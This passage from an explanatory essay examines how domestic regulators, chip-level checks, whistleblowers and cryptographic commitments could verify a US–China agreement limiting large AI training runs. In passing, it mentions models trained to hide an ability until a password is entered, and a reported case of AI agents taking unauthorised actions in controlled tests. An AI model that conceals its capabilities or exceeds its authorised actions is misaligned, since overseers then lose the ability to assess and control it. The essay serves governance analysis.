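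With certification, an international body would not have to inspect every data centre, and companies would share their secrets only with their own governments. Certification could also strengthen weak regulators, since exporters would press their governments to get the certificate. That pressure can be strong in a country like Thailand, which depends on access to foreign markets.

Certification backed by import bans would be much less effective between the United States and China. Few countries could afford to stop buying from either of them, so the threat of a ban would be weakest where a rival most needed it. Both would also want influence over the certifying body, and whichever failed an audit would probably blame the other. Compliance with the ban would also be hard to verify, because it is hard to tell from a finished product which AI model helped to design it.

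Even an honest audit might not show a rival that a regulator is independent, because auditors can check its staff, legal powers and enforcement history much more easily than its actual independence. Certificates also go out of date, as Europe's approval of American privacy oversight did after the president dismissed three members of the privacy board. A certifying organisation would need to suspend a certificate within days of such a dismissal, and it might hesitate to do so when the certificate belongs to a powerful member state.

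Another of the proposal's models, the Financial Action Task Force, is an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. It partly addresses this problem by rating how well a country's system works in practice separately from whether its laws meet the standard. An AI organisation could do the same for regulators, for example by comparing their past reports with the results of surprise inspections. It would then need its own inspectors, which certification was partly meant to avoid.

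The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could have a certified regulator and an uninspected military programme. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Trager and others, examines more direct ways for states to check each other's AI activities. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave neither the power to audit a national regulator.

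## Applying the argument to an AI agreement between the United States and China

National inspectors already count nuclear material, check audits and tally carbon emissions for agreements that foreigners rely on. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would have to find out what the chips in a building had computed, which nobody can tell by looking at the building.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement specific enough to test the arguments on. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on advanced chips. Runs above that threshold would be illegal unless the state had declared them and opened them to monitoring. National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The two governments would jointly control a technical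 secretariat, which would receive a narrow set of those records, compare them with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

Such an agreement would provide only warning, and both countries could still build what they liked. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks it is plausible if neither government expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that expected this and believed it was ahead would lose by announcing its plans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of training and dangerous AI research. This agreement would depend even more on verification. According to AI Frontiers'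 *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer he didn't know whether the United States would consider a pause, partly because China might not pause too.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, the figure in a 2023 American reporting order that President Trump later revoked, and an advanced chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The checkers would then be looking for runs of roughly 2.9 million chip-days or more, such as 30,000 chips working for 96 days.

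### How researchers would check it

Shih and colleagues, the team of Chinese and Western researchers, divide the available verification methods into three types. Oversight-based methods rely on people and institutions that inspect and ask questions, proof-based methods on evidence about a computation that others can check, and infrastructure-based methods on equipment in or around the chips. A domestic regulator would mainly provide oversight, though it could also operate the equipment. The team considers the three approaches complementary and some mechanisms more mature than others.

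*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker of the American research institute RAND and four colleagues, gives a finer breakdown into six layers.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | The rival may not trust whoever designed or made the chips | Versions on sale, but probably hackable |
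| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware | Needs development |
| Physical sensors | Meters compare power use with the declared work | Imprecise | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations deliberately | A small, loyal team may stay silent | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Staff reveal violations by accident | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
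| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking | Third parties cannot easily check the findings | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues think that any of these layers could check compliance by itself if governments built it fully. The layers would also protect one another, since a state would need engineers to tamper with its chips, and one of them might reveal it. But states could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

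In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They expected only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even then. They started from pessimistic assumptions, for instance that states can train a model across many small data centres without losing much efficiency.

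Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, focused more on what governments could use quickly. They rated a chip registry, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, and thought physical inspections were already possible if governments allowed them. They thought chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away, but noted that more access can often make up for missing technology. If the two governments signed an agreement soon, verifying it would therefore depend mostly on people inspecting sites and interviewing staff, many of whom would work for national authorities.

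Estimates of how long it would take to introduce separate monitoring devices differ widely. Harack and colleagues think governments might design, build and install them in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop a device and another year to produce and install it. Both estimates are for a determined effort, and in November 2026 Shih and colleagues were still calling for more research and testing.

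In these proposals, national authorities mostly collect information that others will check. Scher and Thiergart want data centre operators to register every advanced chip with a central regulator and update the entry when they sell it. Baker and colleagues expect a host government to notice a company's violation sooner than foreigners would, and to report it. A government that failed to do so might be complicit, so whether it reported the violation could help show whether the company had acted alone. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, accepts that China, the United States and the EU all have bodies that audit AI developers, but concludes that developers' self-reports do not replace external oversight.

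The proposals also differ on how far to rely on what AI workers report. Scher and Thiergart would let international inspectors interview workers in neutral places with guarantees of safety, and they think interviews and whistleblowers are likely to be effective. Harack and colleagues consider such evidence quick to arrange but too unreliable to support an agreement by itself. Baker and colleagues worry that a government could stop workers' messages from getting out, so they propose that developers regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifying side has secured. Each visit would last the same time so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Employees could also check what their employer had declared about their own work.

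### Five claims a rival would want checked

Daley's agreement requires declarations. The two governments' existing talks suggest two further duties: testing each declared model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. A rival would then want to know whether five things were true.

#### A declared run stayed within its limit

A developer that declared a run of 10^26 operations might secretly continue to three times that number. A domestic regulator could read the company's job schedules, electricity bills and cloud contracts, question its engineers and fine anyone who lied. These methods need no new technology and would probably expose a crude understatement by a private firm.

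Outsiders could check the declaration more directly. The developer would save copies of the model during training, along with the code and data. The outsiders would then rerun randomly chosen segments of the training on chips they trusted and check that the results nearly matched. If a tenth of the segments were false, a sample of 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one. If only a hundredth were false, the chance would be 18 per cent. Power sensors could show whether the chips had done any work beyond what the developer declared. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes recording evidence with network taps and examining random samples on computers with no outside connection.

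Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to forge results it never computed, and that the tests to catch this are unfinished. A training run can also stay within its limit and still lead to the kind of unexpectedly capable model that the agreement was meant to prevent. Training methods keep improving, and developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

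#### The developer carried out the required safety tests

A domestic regulator's reports should be most credible to a rival when they cover tests for dangerous flaws in AI models. The regulator could run the tests itself, with full access to the model, and its government has its own reasons to want those flaws found. But the two governments' interests diverge when a test reveals a capability that the regulator's government would like to keep, such as the ability to break into foreign networks.

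A rival could also have its own tests run without seeing the model. Some chips offer "confidential computing". Both sides submit encrypted material, and only a program they have both approved can use it. The program might release only a pass or fail result. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

A developer could still test one model and deploy another. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that verification tools might support, including that the model running on certain chips is the one that passed the test. Amodo, which is building such tools, says it needs governments and companies to tell it which claims matter most.

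Passing a test does not prove that a model is safe. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing as young and unable to show what a model is inclined to do. A developer could also train a model to hide an ability until someone enters a password.

#### The state reported serious incidents

Because no instrument detects AI incidents, someone has to notice that a model did something harmful, decide that it was serious enough to report, and tell the authorities. A domestic regulator can compel companies to hand over logs and can compare their reports with complaints from victims. It can do much less about an accident inside an intelligence agency that does not report it.

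Foreign victims, independent researchers and journalists would provide most of the outside evidence. Records from network taps might help settle a dispute about what a model did on a particular day, but only after someone had raised the issue.

On 4 August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled tests. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) opens with that report. Dong Ting teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so at least one Chinese specialist evidently took a Western government body's adverse findings seriously. The findings concerned American products, however, which made them easier for a Chinese writer to accept.

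A steady flow of reports of minor incidents should probably reassure a rival more than no reports. Large AI programmes have accidents, and a regulator that never announces one is either not finding them or not allowed to disclose them. But a rival could not tell how many incidents went unreported.

#### No undeclared run took place

This claim is much harder to check than the others because it is about completeness. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show its laws, and even cases in which it enforced them, without showing that it has not secretly evaded them.

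Companies fabricate the most advanced chips in fewer than 20 plants, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors could in principle follow each new chip from the plant to the data centre. If declared work accounts for nearly all the time on nearly all the chips, little capacity is left for undeclared work.

"Nearly all" would have to be very close to all. Suppose a country has two million advanced chips, which supply 730 million chip-days a year. A run at the threshold needs 2.9 million, or 0.4 per cent, so meters that were wrong by one per cent could miss it. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a state should be if a perfect system covered 80 per cent of its rival's hardware. In this example, the other 20 per cent would be 400,000 chips, which could finish the run in about a week if they worked together efficiently. Raising the threshold to 10^27 operations would make a run at the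 threshold ten times larger and so easier to find, but it would also let both countries train much larger models without warning.

A domestic regulator could look for violations by private actors where foreigners can't, such as in customs files, electricity connections and company accounts. Staff might also disclose violations. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, though projects may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

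There would still be uncertainty about chips sold before the registry began and chips that a developer rented in a third country. A Chinese company that acquired American chips in breach of US export controls would also have a strong reason to leave them off a list that Washington could read, even if the company had no plan to break the agreement.

#### A classified government project complied

A domestic regulator with the right clearances could enter a defence ministry's data centre, count the chips and inspect the records. If it reported no violations, that report would still be the least persuasive of the five, because outsiders could check almost none of the details. A rival using satellites could see only the building and perhaps estimate its power supply.

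The United States and China might accept limits on computing equipment more easily than inspection of secret work. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything outside. Such a group can run a trained model, but it cannot efficiently join thousands of other chips to train a large new one. If military sites had only such groups, inspectors could confirm that a large training run was impractical there without learning what the armed forces used AI for.

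Harack and colleagues also describe a more ambitious option, which they call highly speculative, for forces that want to hide their computers from attack. Both sides would inspect and seal a data centre built into a shipping container. Its owner could then move it to a secret location while its instruments kept sending evidence that nobody had tampered with it. However, the instruments might reveal the location, for instance by registering a small earthquake at a particular moment, and the owner would have to bring the container back for repairs.

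Another hypothetical agreement would keep all major training in large, known data centres and let armed forces use finished models in hidden ones. Each side would have to leave its most important development sites exposed to attack, which might discourage it from breaking the agreement. Military planners may find this hard to accept. For the near future, a rival that suspected a secret government training run would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence gathering.

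### Whether technology can replace trust

Some proposals are meant to work without trust. *If you can't trust, then verify* argues that adversaries who don't trust each other at all can still make an AI deal if they design it for distrust from the start. An article in Lawfare argues that one government could run an agreed program on its private data and use cryptography to prove to the other that the program, the data and the result were all correct, without disclosing the data.

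Even sound cryptography leaves several jobs for people, including making the chips. Baker and colleagues point out that each side may distrust the other's suppliers, who could build in a secret weakness. Examining the entire structure of an advanced chip destroys it, so inspectors could only take apart a sample. Simpler monitoring devices are easier to trust because both sides can agree on an open design and dismantle a few at random, but each government would still need engineers it trusts to do that work.

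A domestic regulator faces a much easier technical problem than a treaty inspector. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the two need quite different things from hardware checks. A regulator investigating one company can usually rely on the chipmaker and the cloud provider. A rival state has to assume that the government might have organised all three to deceive it. Equipment that satisfies the regulator may therefore leave the rival state unconvinced.

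Cryptographic proofs can't cover a machine that nobody connected to the verification system, so people have to build the inventory, visit warehouses and ask why a shipment never arrived. They also need legal power to demand records from companies, which only a country's own authorities have within its borders. Even a joint secretariat with excellent cryptographers would depend on Chinese officials to make a Chinese cloud provider cooperate, and on American officials to do the same in the United States.

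Somebody then has to decide what an odd result means. A data centre might use five per cent more power than its declared work requires because of a hidden training job or a faulty cooling system. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts, and then concentrating inspections on the suspect site. If that failed, the verifying side could ask for more intrusive access, demand that some chips be switched off or impose a partial penalty. Each step requires a judgement about what the other government was probably doing.

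Technology does narrow what each state must take on trust. Believing that a sample of sealed meters matches an agreed design requires much less trust than believing what a rival's defence ministry says.

### Daley's three warnings

Daley thinks that the main difficulty will remain even if monitoring technology works well. His first warning draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later war. This conflict is worst when satellites and spies cannot determine compliance and inspectors have to enter sites where forbidden and permitted work happen side by side.

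Missile silos were comparatively easy to monitor because they are large, stay in one place and have one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. A data centre falls between the two. It is large and uses a lot of power, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a laboratory and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do secret work.

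The second warning is that better monitoring can also make spying easier. Even a series of bare compliance certificates could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and information on hiring and purchases, the certificates might reveal when the next model was due. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems could extract from data its rival has stored. A technical advance might therefore lead the inspected state to offer less access.

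Daley takes the third from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that governments decide politically how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year for a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither side derived its number from technical measurements. A country could in fact muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, but opponents of the ban emphasized this possibility and tended to assume that digging such a cavity secretly would be easy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

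Opponents of the agreement in Washington or Beijing could also cite the hidden run that needed 0.4 per cent of a country's chip time as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Supporters could reply that such a run would need tens of thousands of chips for months and hundreds of people who kept quiet. No measurement would settle which risk a government should accept.

These problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, and the resulting doubt helps opponents demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

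#### Letting a domestic body keep the secrets

A domestic regulator might break this circle because it can inspect things its government would never show a rival. Its inspectors could examine a laboratory's training code or a classified computer and report only whether the site complied. Daley says that monitoring should separate the compliance result from all other information and let the inspected state check what its rival has collected and kept. From the inspected state's perspective, using its own cleared officials would serve these aims very well.

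The rival is worse off because it cannot tell whether the regulator removed a trade secret or a violation. If it doubts the regulator's independence, a "yes" without supporting evidence should hardly change its estimate of whether the other state is complying.

Cryptographic commitments, one of the methods that Harack and colleagues describe, could give the rival more protection. A commitment is a short string computed from a file. It does not reveal the file, but it would no longer match if the file were changed. A regulator could collect detailed records and send the joint secretariat only their commitments, on the day it received the records. If a doubt arose six months later, the secretariat could choose some of the records to check. A program agreed by both sides would then check them in a data centre that the two sides had built and guarded together, and would release only its conclusion.

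The regulator could no longer rewrite its files to suit a minister. But it could still have accepted false records on the first day, so the rival would need evidence about that day from sensors, witnesses or intelligence. A check six months later would also give little warning. As Daley says, a system that finds a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information, but too late to warn anyone.

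A domestic regulator is also likely to be least convincing where secrecy matters most. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack his regime. An Iraqi inspectorate could have protected those secrets, but no foreign government would have believed it. A domestic AI regulator's ability to keep secrets would be most useful for commercial secrets at private laboratories, where its government has less reason to make it lie.

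### Making a domestic regulator more informative to a rival

Some design choices would matter more to a foreign government than to voters at home, and national security officials would resist each of them.

The regulator's most important power is a legal right to enter government projects, including classified ones. The law could limit inspectors to counting chips, reading meters and checking how the machines are connected, so they wouldn't need to know what a project was for. Security officials would object that a small group of inspectors would know where every large secret computing site was. A foreign intelligence service that recruited one inspector would learn more than it could from years of satellite images. Using separate teams for separate agencies would reduce the damage, but no team could then confirm that the list of sites was complete.

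The regulator also needs a right to publish that ministers cannot suspend, since officials reportedly suspended publication of CAISSI's evaluations. It could issue a short report in a standard form on fixed dates, giving the number of sites it visited, any refusals of access and its conclusion. If it sent a copy to the joint secretariat before its own government read the report, a minister could not alter the text unnoticed, and a missing report would be a warning. But an adverse report about a secret project would inform every hostile government as well as the treaty partner. Even reporting that access was refused could hint at when a new site had opened. A confidential report to the secretariat would limit that exposure, but the public and the legislature would then be less able to defend the regulator.

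Protected whistleblowers could report some of what inspectors miss. An engineer who told a foreign power about a secret military project would normally be committing a serious crime. A law could give the engineer a legal way to report it by allowing disclosure to the domestic regulator and requiring the regulator to tell the secretariat that it had received a credible report. Counterintelligence officers would worry that foreigners could use this channel to recruit employees, or that a disgruntled employee could use it to pass on designs. Baker and colleagues would address these risks with an agreed list of questions, strict limits on how much anyone could disclose, and rewards only for claims that others had confirmed. They also mention asylum as a possible incentive, but the whistleblower's own government might see a rival's offer of asylum as an invitation to defect.

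Foreign observers could watch the regulator work without seeing everything it saw. They might choose sites at random from the registry, check that the seals on the meters were intact and wait outside while cleared inspectors examined the classified equipment. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews, and these people could also serve as observers. Security services would assume that some observers were spies, who could learn a good deal just from which areas were closed to them. But the more a government restricted observers, the less reassuring their presence would be. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would make many visits easier but would not help with data centres that were secret.

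Observers would matter especially in China. *Local detours on a narrow path* calls true regulatory independence there unrealistic, but considers competence, transparency and oversight plausible goals. It cites nuclear power, where the IAEA inspects Chinese sites alongside two national bodies within Party-led ministries. This precedent shows that China can work with foreign inspectors on sensitive equipment. It is less informative about hidden military projects, because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and the inspections are not meant to establish whether it has nuclear weapons.

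The two countries could run joint tests without either having to believe that the other's regulator is independent. Each regulator could arrange for a cooperating data centre to conceal a mock training run, and the other's experts could try to find it. After enough trials, both governments would have measurements instead of guesses about how often their methods worked. Daley suggests that such work could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Some of the contacts already exist. In March 2026 researchers from the Safe AI Forum, the American organisation that published the paper by Shih and colleagues, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare domestic rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

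International experts on detecting nuclear explosions did similar technical work for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty adopted many of their ideas. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. The security objection is that testing what monitors can find also reveals what they miss, so a cheat could learn how large a run it can hide. Daley would give the most sensitive results to a panel that both sides had cleared or trusted, and would publish the panel's conclusions and margins of error but not its methods. Both governments would still have to accept that some of the other side's experts knew the gaps in the system.
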